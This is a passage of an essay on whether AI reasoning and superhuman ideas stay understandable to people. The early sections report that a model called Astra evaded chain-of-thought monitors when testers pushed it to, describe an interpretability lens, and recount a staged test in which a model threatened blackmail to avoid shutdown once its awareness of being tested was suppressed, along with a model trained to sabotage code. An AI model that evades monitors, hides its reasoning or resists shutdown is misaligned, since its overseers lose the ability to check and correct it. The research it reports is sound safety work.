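Astra did turn out to be harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. It is also better at controlling what it writes there. According to Forkast, OpenAI's measure of this control rose from 16.1 to 60.9 per cent. When testers pushed Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

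The drop in monitorability can't be due only to Astra writing less. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes OpenAI's finding that monitorability was significantly lower at most output lengths. Forkast blames the looped architecture. OpenAI has not drawn that connection, and Pachocki expects monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. He promised to publish more details of the design, which outsiders would need to judge whether the architecture is responsible.

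OpenAI also found that Astra behaves better than GPT-5.6 Sol, drawing about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. Fewer flags could mean that Astra misbehaves less or that it reveals less, and if the flags depend partly on the chain of thought, Astra's lower monitorability makes it harder to tell which. Records of the model's actions, such as file deletions, are better evidence because they don't depend on what the model writes in its reasoning.

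Most of the evasions came from tests in which researchers told the model to evade, so they show that it can evade, but not that it is inclined to. OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra hides coded messages in ordinary-looking text. The company thinks this suggests the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, which fits the argument about layers.

### Pachocki's "alien mind"

Three days after the release, Pachocki published his essay on why this trend alarms him. He describes AI as "grown more than designed". Developers repeat a simple improvement step an enormous number of times, which produces a system so complex that studying it resembles neuroscience. They can find small mechanisms inside it, but the way it works as a whole "evades a description we can fully understand". Large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them, and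 these results become harder to interpret as the systems improve.

The comparison with neuroscience suggests that this opacity doesn't depend on superior intelligence. Biologists can't fully describe how a mouse's brain works either, even though mice are less intelligent than people. A network that plays mediocre chess may be as hard to understand as one that plays brilliantly, if the same kind of training produced both.

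Pachocki worries most about generalisation, how a system behaves in situations unlike those in its training. In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but broke other limits that training in different settings should have taught them. Nobody has a satisfactory theory of when such failures will happen. Developers therefore have to observe a model to check whether their alignment methods have worked, and he thinks the ability to check is arguably more important at present than the methods themselves.

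OpenAI has relied mainly on chain-of-thought monitoring for this. Pachocki gives three reasons why it is becoming less dependable. First, models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, so they can no longer keep the reasoning fully separate from what they grade. Second, models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Third, they can do more without writing out their reasoning.

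He hopes to repair some of this, for example by combining the text with monitors that have direct access to activations, but he doesn't claim that this will be enough. He thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, and he wants mandatory safety standards as well as voluntary slowdowns. This admission is somewhat more credible because he works for one of the companies that would have to slow down. But he also writes that OpenAI is directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier.

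### Looking inside the network

Two months before Astra's release, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which describes a way to read some of what a model doesn't write. They looked for activations that put a model in a position to say a particular word, even if it never says it.

Let h stand for the list of numbers at one layer. A tiny change in h alters the numbers in the final layer, both for the current token and for later ones. The researchers measured these effects across 1,000 prompts and averaged them into a table J:

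J = average of (change in final layer ÷ small change in h).

The model already has a table W that converts final-layer numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Putting the two together gives

scores = W × norm(J × h),

where "norm" rescales the numbers to a standard size. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that h would, on average, make the model more likely to say. The averaging matters because, in a single prompt, an activation may favour a word for reasons peculiar to that prompt.

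The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table like J. When they asked Claude Opus 4.5 to work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without showing its working, the lens picked up 21, then 42, then 49 in progressively later layers. Typically only about 25 of these word patterns are active at once, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

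A readout like this might only reflect work that the network does elsewhere. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this possibility to a scoreboard, which follows a game without affecting it. To test it, the researchers asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. When they replaced the "spider" pattern in the model's activations with the "ant" pattern, its answer changed from 8 to 6.

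They then split the network's representation of a concept into the part the lens can read and the rest, and swapped each part separately. In one test, the model had to name an item it had silently chosen, such as a sport. In another, it had to answer a question with an unspoken middle step, like the one about the spider.

| What the researchers swapped | Swapped-in item among the model's top five choices | Answer to the two-step question changed to match |
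|---|---|---|
| The lens's own word patterns | 88% | 60% |
| Readable part of the full representation | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the representation | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the readable part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The readable part made up only 6 or 7 per cent of the representation in the first test and roughly 10 to 15 per cent in the second, yet it accounted for most of the effect. This is good news for outsiders, because the part they can read matters far more than its size suggests. But about 40 per cent of the swaps in the two-step test failed even when they used the lens's own patterns, so the lens does not capture everything.

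Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the strongest readable patterns. Claude could still classify text and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on multi-step reasoning fell to nearly zero. On school mathematics problems, its performance fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly. The researchers think the written steps replaced what the model would otherwise have had to hold internally. If so, the lens may be able to read some of the reasoning that a model no longer writes out.

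Other processing never passes through the part that researchers can read. When Claude read a passage in Spanish and researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in that part, it named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Both tasks used its knowledge of the language, but continuing the text was well practised and didn't depend on the readable copy. A harmful behaviour that training had reinforced often enough might bypass the readable part in the same way.

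Researchers have nevertheless used the lens to find things that developers want to know. In a staged test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails that gave it an opportunity to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It didn't, but the lens showed that words such as "fake" and "fictional" were active inside it. When the researchers suppressed the patterns for these words, the model sometimes did threaten blackmail, so part of its good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test. In another case, the lens picked up "secretly" and "fraud" in a model that colleagues had trained to sabotage code, even when its output looked unremarkable. The researchers already knew about the sabotage training, however, and an auditor who doesn't know what to look for has a harder job.

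Even a good readout is only a list of words, so it may contain "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are related. At some positions, the researchers couldn't interpret the readout at all. They don't consider the lens sufficient for monitoring a model.

### Would an efficient society look like noise?

Hutter points out that perfectly compressed data look like noise, which suggests that outsiders would eventually be unable to read either an AI system's reasoning or its inner workings. His point about compression is correct. Suppose a lighthouse keeper records whether there was fog on each of 1,000 nights, and fog comes on one night in ten, independently of the night before. If he writes 1 for fog and 0 for a clear night, anyone can see that the log is mostly 0s. A very good compression program can shorten it to about 469 digits, in which 0s and 1s are equally common and no digit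 helps to predict the next, because the program could use any remaining pattern to shorten the log further.

The stranger can't tell the log from coin tosses unless she has the matching decompression program, which would let her recover the record of every night. Even if she guessed the right program, the output wouldn't prove that the log was a real record, because 469 real coin tosses would also decompress into a plausible record of fog.

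A superintelligence could not read the digits without the decoder either, because nothing in them distinguishes them from random digits.

The argument also assumes that the society compresses everything as far as possible, but there are reasons not to. One wrong digit in a perfectly compressed file can garble everything after it, so anyone sending messages over an unreliable channel adds some repetition back. Minds also have to unpack information before they can use it, so anyone who could copy a whole mind would copy its decoder too, although they might not recognise it. Someone who could only intercept the signals between two data centres would find them much harder to decode. Hutter himself qualified the conclusion with a "maybe".

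Hutter's second argument was based on the imaginary library that contains every possible book. Such a library contains no information, because "all possible books" describes it completely, and finding a particular book takes as much information as the book itself contains. He feared that a society that produced too much might collapse into something similar. But this happens only if the society keeps everything with equal care. If scientists discard a thousand failed designs and build one, an observer can learn a great deal from their choice.

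The Jacobian lens partially decodes a real network, and the researchers derived it from the network itself. Other decoders might work on text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) suggests that an AI monitor could understand reasoning that people can't, and *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) proposes training a second model to translate such reasoning into readable text.

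People would then need a way to check the translation without being able to read the original. One existing method has a model describe an activation in words, then tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have preserved most of the information. The test is useful but incomplete, because the words could carry the information in a form that misleads a human reader.

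### The price of staying readable

Developers can require readable reasoning, but they give up some efficiency. If a model chooses from 100,000 tokens, each written token can carry at most about 17 bits of information, while the activations behind it consist of thousands of numbers. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power. A company that refused to use them might therefore need two to ten times as much computing power for the same result.

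If software efficiency doubles every four months, that puts the company four to 13 months behind. Few companies would accept such a delay alone, but if all of them followed the same rule, none would fall behind the others. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged Pachocki to lead work on a common standard with detailed technical specifications.

Such a standard would need a way to measure readability. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes having an ordinary language model grade the text for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the reasoning behind the answer). Developers would also have to test what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, because even perfectly clear text offers little protection if the model can carry out a catastrophic plan in a single pass.

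Korbak and colleagues suggest that companies publish the results and consider them when deciding what to train and release. If a model becomes less readable partway through training, for instance, the company could go back to an earlier version. But the group would weigh readability against other goals. A small loss in monitorability could be worth accepting if grading a model's reasoning made the model much safer.

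Most of the threats to readability come from companies' choices about whether to loop a network, grade its reasoning, or let outsiders see the text. Two of Pachocki's three reasons are harder to address, because models that improve in general also get better at managing their own reasoning and at working without it. Even so, a model that can conceal a plan doesn't necessarily have one, and a network with a fixed number of layers can only take a limited number of steps without writing them down. Finding no sign of a plan is less reassuring when a system is more intelligent, but greater intelligence doesn't by itself make the system unreadable.

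People may find it harder to control design choices during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems would increasingly design their successors. If people asked only for performance, these systems would choose an unreadable design over a readable one if it did the same work with a tenth of the computing power, even if they had no wish to hide anything. People could prevent this by also asking for readability, as long as they could still test for it. But even an honest and complete account of a system's reasoning might contain ideas that no human could follow.

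## Whether some ideas are beyond human understanding

Vinge thought people might understand none of a superintelligence's best ideas, even if it explained them patiently and they had unlimited time to listen, because the gap between post-humans and people would be roughly like the gap between people and goldfish. In a 2008 interview, which Orban (2024) published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he remarked that a goldfish could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon.

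### Goldfish, chimpanzees and language

Robin Hanson answered Vinge in 1998 that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem unable to understand anything abstract. Their failure is therefore weak evidence about whether one creature capable of abstract thought can understand another. People have a general language, which lets them make claims about almost anything, including things they have never seen. Hanson thought this was a sharp boundary, like the one between very limited calculating devices and general-purpose computers. A pocket calculator can never play chess, but an obsolete general-purpose computer with enough memory can run the latest chess program, perhaps taking weeks over each move.

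If minds are like this, people crossed the boundary when they acquired language, and a superintelligence would be on the same side of it. Another participant in the debate compared the gap between people and superhuman minds to the gap between a computer with 4 kilobytes of memory and one with 16 megabytes. That difference is big, but much smaller than the difference between a computer and a wristwatch. Hanson accepted that understanding the new minds might take concepts nobody had developed yet, but he saw little reason to think those concepts couldn't be explained to people.

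Hal Finney pointed out that insects can predict the parts of human behaviour that matter to them. His point addresses the worry about safety rather than the one about understanding, since it suggests that outsiders might be fairly safe without learning any new ideas.

Vinge's analogy is harder to answer if the animal is a chimpanzee rather than a goldfish. In the email discussion that Finney and colleagues recorded, Vinge wrote that the change would very likely be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, and he mentioned the goldfish only as a joke. Chimpanzees make tools and solve puzzles, so they probably have some capacity for abstraction, but nobody has taught one algebra. Hanson could reply that chimpanzees still lack general language. Vinge could then ask how anyone knows that no further step of this kind is possible.

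Given enough time and memory, an ordinary computer can carry out any computation that any known machine can. It is much less clear whether a person with enough time and memory could understand everything that a more intelligent system could.

### Cognitive closure and universal explainers

The philosopher Colin McGinn calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts could never let it grasp that theory. He argued in 1989 that monkeys can understand things that rats can't, and people can understand things that monkeys can't. He saw no reason to think that the series ends with us.

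His main example was how brains produce consciousness. People know their own consciousness through introspection and the brain through observation, and neither method shows them both. McGinn thought that no concept people could form from either source would explain the link, although the link is an ordinary part of nature that a differently built mind might find obvious. His claim is about explanations, not experiences that outsiders cannot imagine.

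The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that anyone can understand. A human brain can carry out any computation if it has enough time and memory, and people can add to both with notebooks and machines. Any understanding a superintelligence has must be a process that a computer could run, so Deutsch concludes that a person could come to understand the same thing. He thinks believing that humans could never explain some part of nature is much like believing in the supernatural.

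This argument is weakest where it moves from carrying out a computation to understanding it. A clerk can work out a stranger's tax by following instructions on a form, such as adding line 12 to line 15 and entering zero if the result is negative. She will get the right figure without knowing why the law allows a deduction. Likewise, if she worked through a superintelligence's program on paper, she would reproduce its conclusions but might understand none of them.

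Deutsch can answer that for the clerk to understand the program, it would have to run as her own thinking rather than on her paper. But a computer can load any program in seconds, while a brain has to build new concepts slowly from those it already has. Nobody knows whether a brain can reach every concept this way.

People's failure to explain consciousness is also only weak evidence for McGinn's claim that they can't, since they failed for thousands of years to explain why children resemble their parents before they succeeded. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that a monkey can't understand even the questions about electrons, let alone the answers. People can at least ask how the brain produces consciousness, which makes them much less like the monkey, though it doesn't guarantee that they can understand the answer.

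It would be hard to settle with an example whether some ideas are beyond human understanding, because stating an idea clearly enough to show that humans can't understand it would be some evidence that they can. We should therefore expect nobody to produce a clear case whether or not such ideas exist, so the evidence has to be indirect.

### Limits of memory and time

An idea can be out of reach in practice even if Deutsch is right. Suppose a proof has a billion steps, each simple enough for a schoolchild to follow. Someone who read one step a second would finish in about 32 years if she read without stopping, or 95 years if she read for eight hours a day. By the end she would have forgotten nearly all of it, so she might not be able to explain why the theorem was true.

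How much this matters depends on how the proof is organised. A proof might have an outline of 1,000 steps, each proved in 1,000 smaller steps, each of which is proved in 1,000 more. The bottom level would then have a billion steps, but a reader could get through the outline in 17 minutes. She could follow one line of argument from the outline down to the smallest details in about 50 minutes. She would have to trust the rest, though she could choose which parts to check.

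A proof that works through a billion unrelated cases has no such outline. The best-known proof of this general type, though much smaller, is Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's 1976 proof that four colours are enough for any flat map on which neighbouring countries must have different colours. They used a computer to check nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. Mathematicians could follow the strategy, but some complained that the proof didn't really show why the theorem was true.

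Even with large libraries, memory limits what people can understand, because they can think about only a few separate things at once. They partly get around this by learning to treat many things as one. A beginner looking at a chessboard may see 25 separate pieces where a master sees five or six familiar groups. Better explanations also help. Only a handful of people could do calculus in the 1670s, and teenagers now learn it at school.

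People's confusion about an idea today is therefore weak evidence that they could never understand it. They might understand it after good teachers had spent a century working out how to explain it. An intelligence explosion would not leave time for that, and outsiders who needed the idea within a month might be no better off than if they could never understand it.

The difference still matters, because limits of time and memory have remedies. People can use better notation, ask for shorter explanations or get help from machines. They can also change themselves. Vinge told Orban that his claims about unintelligibility might be moot if people became smarter along the way. He recalled that in 1982 the roboticist Hans Moravec agreed with everything Vinge said about the Singularity except the name. Moravec meant to "ride that curve" and expected what was going on to be quite clear to him. But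 by then he would have been an insider in Hutter's sense. For people who stayed as they were, the only benefit would be that a former human might be willing to explain things to them.

### What a group understands

Another remedy is to use more people. Hanson thought that individuals can handle only so much complexity but that humanity as a whole has no such limit, since groups already understand things that no member does. Damien Sullivan made a similar point in the discussion that Finney and colleagues recorded. He had heard that no one person can fully understand a Boeing 747 and concluded that companies are already superintelligences of a sort, able to produce things that "our minds aren't big enough to grasp".

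One could object that this is division of labour, not understanding. An engineer who designs an airliner's wing needs to know the engine's weight and thrust, but not how its blades survive temperatures that would melt ordinary metal. The engine's designers can explain the blades, but they may be unable to explain the shape of the wing.

The objection makes no difference to most of the things we want understanding for. If each part has someone who understands it, and other people understand how the parts fit together, the company can repair the aircraft, improve it and explain to an investigator why it crashed.

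The arrangement works because an airliner can be divided into parts with fairly simple connections between them, and engineers work hard to keep those connections simple. Some things can't be divided this way. If one person hears only the first half of a joke and another hears only the punchline, neither will laugh, and adding more listeners won't help. For a group to understand an idea that none of its members understands, the idea must be divisible into parts that each make sense to someone in the group.

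The classification of the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, is a mathematical proof close to the limit of human understanding. About 100 mathematicians contributed to it, in several hundred articles that run to tens of thousands of pages. Very few people have ever understood the whole proof. As the experts aged, some of them began to write a shorter version, partly because they feared that nobody would be left who could follow the original, even though the articles would survive.

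### Teaching grandmasters a program's ideas

Chess is a good source of indirect evidence because programs are far stronger than people, and players have been writing down what they know for centuries. Researchers can therefore make a reasonable guess about which of a program's ideas are new.

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company Google DeepMind, learned chess only by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) nevertheless found many human chess concepts in the activations of AlphaZero's neural network, so the program's ideas were not completely alien.

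Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for the concepts that humans don't have. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations of the game. The researchers took a continuation that it preferred and one that it considered worse, and recorded the network's activations at each position along both. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the lists of activations at the same step of the better and worse continuations, they searched for a list of numbers v that satisfies

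v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step,

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Among the lists that satisfied this condition, they chose one with small entries, most of them zero. It represents something that increases when AlphaZero follows its preferred plan. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

Many such lists might be useless or already familiar to humans, so the researchers kept a concept only if another AI system played the relevant positions better after seeing examples of it. The concept also had to contain information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games. For each remaining concept, they collected chess positions in which the best plan depended on it.

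In one of these positions, White is attacking the black king, and most players would capture with a rook and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen and starts moving its pieces to the other side of the board. This looks wrong because it takes the pressure off the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. The researchers found it hard to describe such concepts without oversimplifying, so they taught them through examples.

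Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles in total. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports the share of each player's answers that matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
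|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 42% |
| Second | 33% | 58% |
| Third | 25% | 42% |
| Fourth | 38% | 44% |

These percentages fit tests of 12 puzzles for three of the players and 16 for the fourth. If so, the players solved five, three, two and one more puzzles than before. A gain of one puzzle could easily be luck. If the teaching had done nothing and each player was as likely to get worse as better, there would still be a one in 16 chance of all four improving. Because all four were taught, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from warming up. Schut and colleagues describe the study as preliminary and as a proof of concept.

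The players' comments also suggested that they understood and appreciated AlphaZero's plans, but they still missed slightly more than half of the puzzles after the teaching.

The result counts against the strongest reading of the goldfish analogy, because in at least one domain people seem to have learned new ideas from a far stronger player that couldn't answer their questions. It is much weaker evidence about how often this would be possible, because the researchers discarded every concept that another AI system couldn't learn and then chose some of the best chess players in the world as pupils. The discarded concepts might have been useless, or might have been the ones that no human could grasp.

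Go players had a similar experience on a larger scale. In 2016 AlphaGo, another DeepMind program, played a move against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, that surprised him and the commentators. Professionals later studied Go programs closely and adopted moves their teachers had discouraged, such as invading a corner very early in the game. But a player can copy a move that a program rates highly without knowing why it is good, and his results will improve whether or not he understands it.

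### Hundreds of proofs

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased AI model. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and selected the results it considered significant, which fall into 372 groups of related results. One manuscript claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to certain hard problems. Another claims progress towards the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about a function closely connected with the prime numbers.

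OpenAI also released versions of many proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Someone translates a theorem and its proof into Lean code, and the computer checks that each step follows from earlier ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version.

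For the other results, mathematicians have to read the arguments, and some of the arguments were wrong. The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that the error invalidated the main argument of one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts, in some cases to repair proofs or correct claims.

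Reports differ on who found the mistake. OpenAI says an internal audit found it, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while the November report credits outside experts. If outsiders did find it, they must have followed at least that part of the argument. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the papers to be correct or fixable, but he thinks some of the unchecked proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

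Mathematicians are taking longer to accept the results than the computers took to produce them. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and found seven relevant. Only one had a formal check. He expects acceptance to take time. The independent group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release had not endorsed the findings when they appeared.

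Some readers couldn't get far enough to judge. Melissa Lee of Monash University says in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. But Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work, so the quality evidently varied.

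These complaints are mostly about the writing, and bad writing isn't evidence that an idea is beyond human understanding. Human mathematicians have also written proofs that experts couldn't follow. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki posted about 500 pages that he said proved the abc conjecture, which concerns the relationship between addition and multiplication. Many specialists gave up on them, and two who persisted concluded that the argument had a gap. OpenAI has promised clearer explanations in future releases and plans to fund workshops on the results. If better explanations are enough for mathematicians to understand the results, then the ideas were not beyond human understanding.

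### Knowing that and knowing why

Even when a computer checks a proof perfectly, people still have two jobs. The first is to confirm that the code states the theorem they care about. The proof checker Lean would accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is divisible by 7, because no such numbers exist and so there are no exceptions. A careless reader might think they had learned something about primes. In an advanced field, a mistake of this kind could be buried deep in a definition.

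A less serious case is OpenAI's earlier result on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid motion. OpenAI published a written solution and a Lean version on 8 September. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the two and found that the code does not match the paper. Hansen thinks the code correctly solves the problem, and OpenAI says the model may have found two different proofs. So the theorem may well be true, but mathematicians who read the paper were studying an argument that nobody had formally checked.

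The other job is to find out why the theorem is true, and a computer check contributes little to it. A small example shows the difference. The sums of the first few odd numbers are 1, then 1 + 3 = 4, then 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and the total is always a square. To prove this, suppose that the first n odd numbers add up to n². The next odd number is 2n + 1, and

n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)²,

so the next total is a square too. Someone can check every line of this and still wonder where the squares came from.

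The same argument can be made with n² pebbles arranged in a square. To make the next larger square, you add a row of n pebbles along one side, a column of n along an adjacent side, and one in the corner between them. That takes 2n + 1 pebbles, which is the next odd number. The pebbles make it obvious why the total has to be a square, and a reader might go on to ask what happens when she builds cubes.

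Someone who only wants to use a theorem may not need to know why it is true, and a supervisor can often rely on results that she can check but could not have found. But people who know why a result is true can tell where else it might apply. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast computers can solve certain problems. If the disproof is correct, researchers might be able to speed up some tasks they had given up on. To work out which ones, and by how much, they would need to understand the argument as well as know that the hypothesis is false.

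A solution can also be verified well before people understand it. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, and formalising and verifying the solution took another 17. Mathematicians were still trying to follow it almost two months later.

A related claim may take longer to check. OpenAI says its model has proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, rests on sound mathematics. The proof is 1,147 pages long, and Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI is keeping it private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. At an hour per page, a specialist would need about 29 working weeks to read it once.

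If mathematicians never understand a proof like that, its length will be enough to explain why. A short proof would be a better test of whether some ideas are beyond human understanding. Suppose a computer had checked a ten-page proof and experts agreed that the code stated the right theorem. If none of them could say why the theorem was true after years of work and as many rewritten explanations as they asked for, McGinn's view would look much stronger. Mathematicians have had only a few months with OpenAI's results, and many of the papers have not yet had even one good rewrite.

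## Changes in human nature as seen from outside

Hans Moravec expected to understand the Singularity because he planned to change along with it. If many people did the same, by adding machinery to their brains or running as software, those who stayed as they were would share the world with former humans. The unchanged people might be able to follow every proof these minds produced and still have no idea what the people they once knew were now like.

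### Selves that copy, merge and change size

Vinge thought the deepest problem with the Singularity was that it contradicts some of our most basic notions of what it is to exist. One is the notion of a self, which becomes unclear if minds can copy and merge parts of themselves.

Suppose a woman who runs as software copies herself. One copy promises her house to her brother, and the other promises it to a buyer. The copies later merge into one mind that remembers making both promises in good faith. An outsider can't settle the matter by asking which promise she really made, because ordinary ideas about promising, guilt and ownership depend on each person having a single stream of memory.

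Vinge thought the problem would arise even in the kindest version of the future, because people would want to live forever. After a few thousand years, a mind of fixed capacity would resemble a tape loop more than a person, so anyone who wanted to live indefinitely would have to keep growing. He wondered what fellow-feeling such a mind could have with the soul it started as. But he thought that knowledge, memory and thought need never be lost, and that people might learn to tell self from other by the bandwidth of the connection between them.

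Outsiders already deal with companies that split and merge. After a merger, the new firm usually takes on the debts of both, and creditors know whom to sue. Lawmakers could write a similar rule for the woman with two promises. Sympathy would be harder to replace, because nobody has merged with a copy of himself, and people understand one another partly by imagining themselves in the other's place.

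### A horizon that moves with the observer

In an email discussion that Finney and colleagues recorded, Michael Lorrey argued that a singularity is really a horizon, which nobody ever reaches. As people became more intelligent, they could imagine more and so see further ahead. They would always think of themselves as human and of the superhuman as something still to come.

Lorrey thought some people must already find the civilisation of the internet superhumanly incomprehensible. Damien Broderick, another participant, joked that this must be why they used worshipful terms like "geek" and "nerd". He had a point, since people can be baffled by a way of life without thinking it superior. Lorrey's example is also about unfamiliarity. Someone who has never seen a computer can learn to use one in a few weeks with the brain she already has, so the example doesn't show that people could bridge a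 gap between different kinds of mind as easily.

He was probably right about the participants, though. Hutter points out that if a software world and everyone in it speed up together, the inhabitants will notice no change except that the world outside seems to slow down.

Vinge conceded that a person who became greater than human would more accurately call the event a "horizon". He still preferred "singularity", partly because "horizon" suggests that the same person continues beyond it. He compared the change to a four-cell embryo growing into a child. The child could be called an enhanced embryo and includes everything the embryo was, but the change seemed to him too large for the word "horizon".

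The comparison with a four-cell embryo shows that gradual growth can produce something entirely different, but it exaggerates the break in identity, because the embryo has no memories or plans to lose and an adult who enhances her brain does. A three-year-old may be a closer comparison. Most adults remember very little of being three, yet they don't think the child they were has died. Whether an augmented person could say the same of her earlier self would depend on how much of her memory and character survived.

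The moving horizon does not help people who stay where they are. Lorrey told them not to feel bad because there would always be "niches and reservations" for people at every level, but the history of reservations makes this a poor consolation.

### How far a brain can be extended

Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence would probably be much easier than finding out what a mind is and then building a superhuman AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He thought that even in 1993, a person with a doctorate and a good computer could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test.

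He also considered direct links to the brain. A link that carried only 100 bits a second would help stroke patients who could otherwise communicate only through menus, and one connected to the optic nerve might carry about a million. Adding a fast channel to those the brain already has would be much harder. He suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains would grow with the connection already in place.

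Because a brain's capacity is limited, Hutter expects such links either to stop helping or to leave the person mostly artificial. Suppose the brain and the added machinery do equal work at first, and the amount the machinery does doubles every year while the brain's stays the same. After ten years, the brain does about 0.1% of the total. Hutter would call this person "effectively virtual".

But something that does little of the work can have a lot of control. A ship's captain supplies none of the power that moves the ship, yet she decides where it goes. A biological brain might likewise keep choosing the aims while machinery did nearly all the thinking. The captain understands navigation, however. If the machinery dealt with matters the brain couldn't grasp, the brain might do little more than approve options the machinery had prepared. The extended person would then relate to her own machinery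 much as an outsider relates to a superintelligence.

Vinge had hoped to find that amplifying human intelligence was clearly safer than building AI, but about all he was sure of was that his proposals deserved consideration and might give people more options. One of his informal reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that humans have inherited a tendency to treat competition as deadly, and that a mind built from scratch might be more benign.

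The best argument for amplification is that an amplified person starts out with human values, whereas developers may fail to give an AI the goals they intend. Outsiders also have a rough idea of the ways powerful people go wrong, and they have courts and elections to restrain them. Both advantages would shrink as the machinery took over more of the person's thinking, and neither is very reassuring if the first person to be amplified is a tyrant.

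### What the unchanged would lack

In 1974 the philosopher Thomas Nagel asked what it is like to be a bat. Bats find their way by listening to the echoes of their own calls. A scientist could learn everything about a bat's ears and brain without learning how the world seems to the bat. If the scientist hung upside down in an attic and imagined catching insects in his mouth, he would learn at most what it would be like for him to behave as a bat does. An outsider with a complete wiring diagram of an augmented friend would be in the same position.

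The philosopher L. A. Paul has studied what this kind of ignorance means for people who could become the creature in question. She calls an experience transformative if it teaches someone what something is like, which she could not have learned otherwise, and also changes her core preferences or goals (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Transformative Experience*). Tasting Vegemite for the first time probably does only the first. Becoming a parent may do both, and major changes to the brain probably would.

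Paul (2019) imagines that Dracula invites someone to become a vampire. Even if he knows as much about vampires as any human can, he doesn't know what it will be like to be one, and a friend explains that he can find out only by becoming one.

Bostrom granted that nobody today could imagine how life would feel in his pleasure-filled universe, and that in this sense posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. But he thought unaugmented humans might still predict much of how posthumans would think and behave.

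The example of bats supports his claim. A hunting bat calls faster as it closes in on an insect, at up to about 200 calls a second. Biologists have learned this, and many moths can hear the calls and dive out of the way, without having to know what it is like to be a bat.

Biologists have watched bats for a long time, but nobody has yet watched a person in permanent extreme bliss. Such a person might sit still and want nothing, or work tirelessly to protect whatever kept her happy. Knowing how the bliss felt could help an outsider guess which she would do. After watching her for a few months, he would need that knowledge much less, so his ignorance would matter most when the first people changed.

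A correct forecast can also leave out what matters most. Damien Sullivan suggested in the 1998 discussion that people might dissolve into "an inhuman soup of thinking abilities" while an economist noticed only a modest rise in national output. The economist's figures might be accurate, but a mother couldn't learn from them whether her son still existed.

### Choosing a life one cannot imagine

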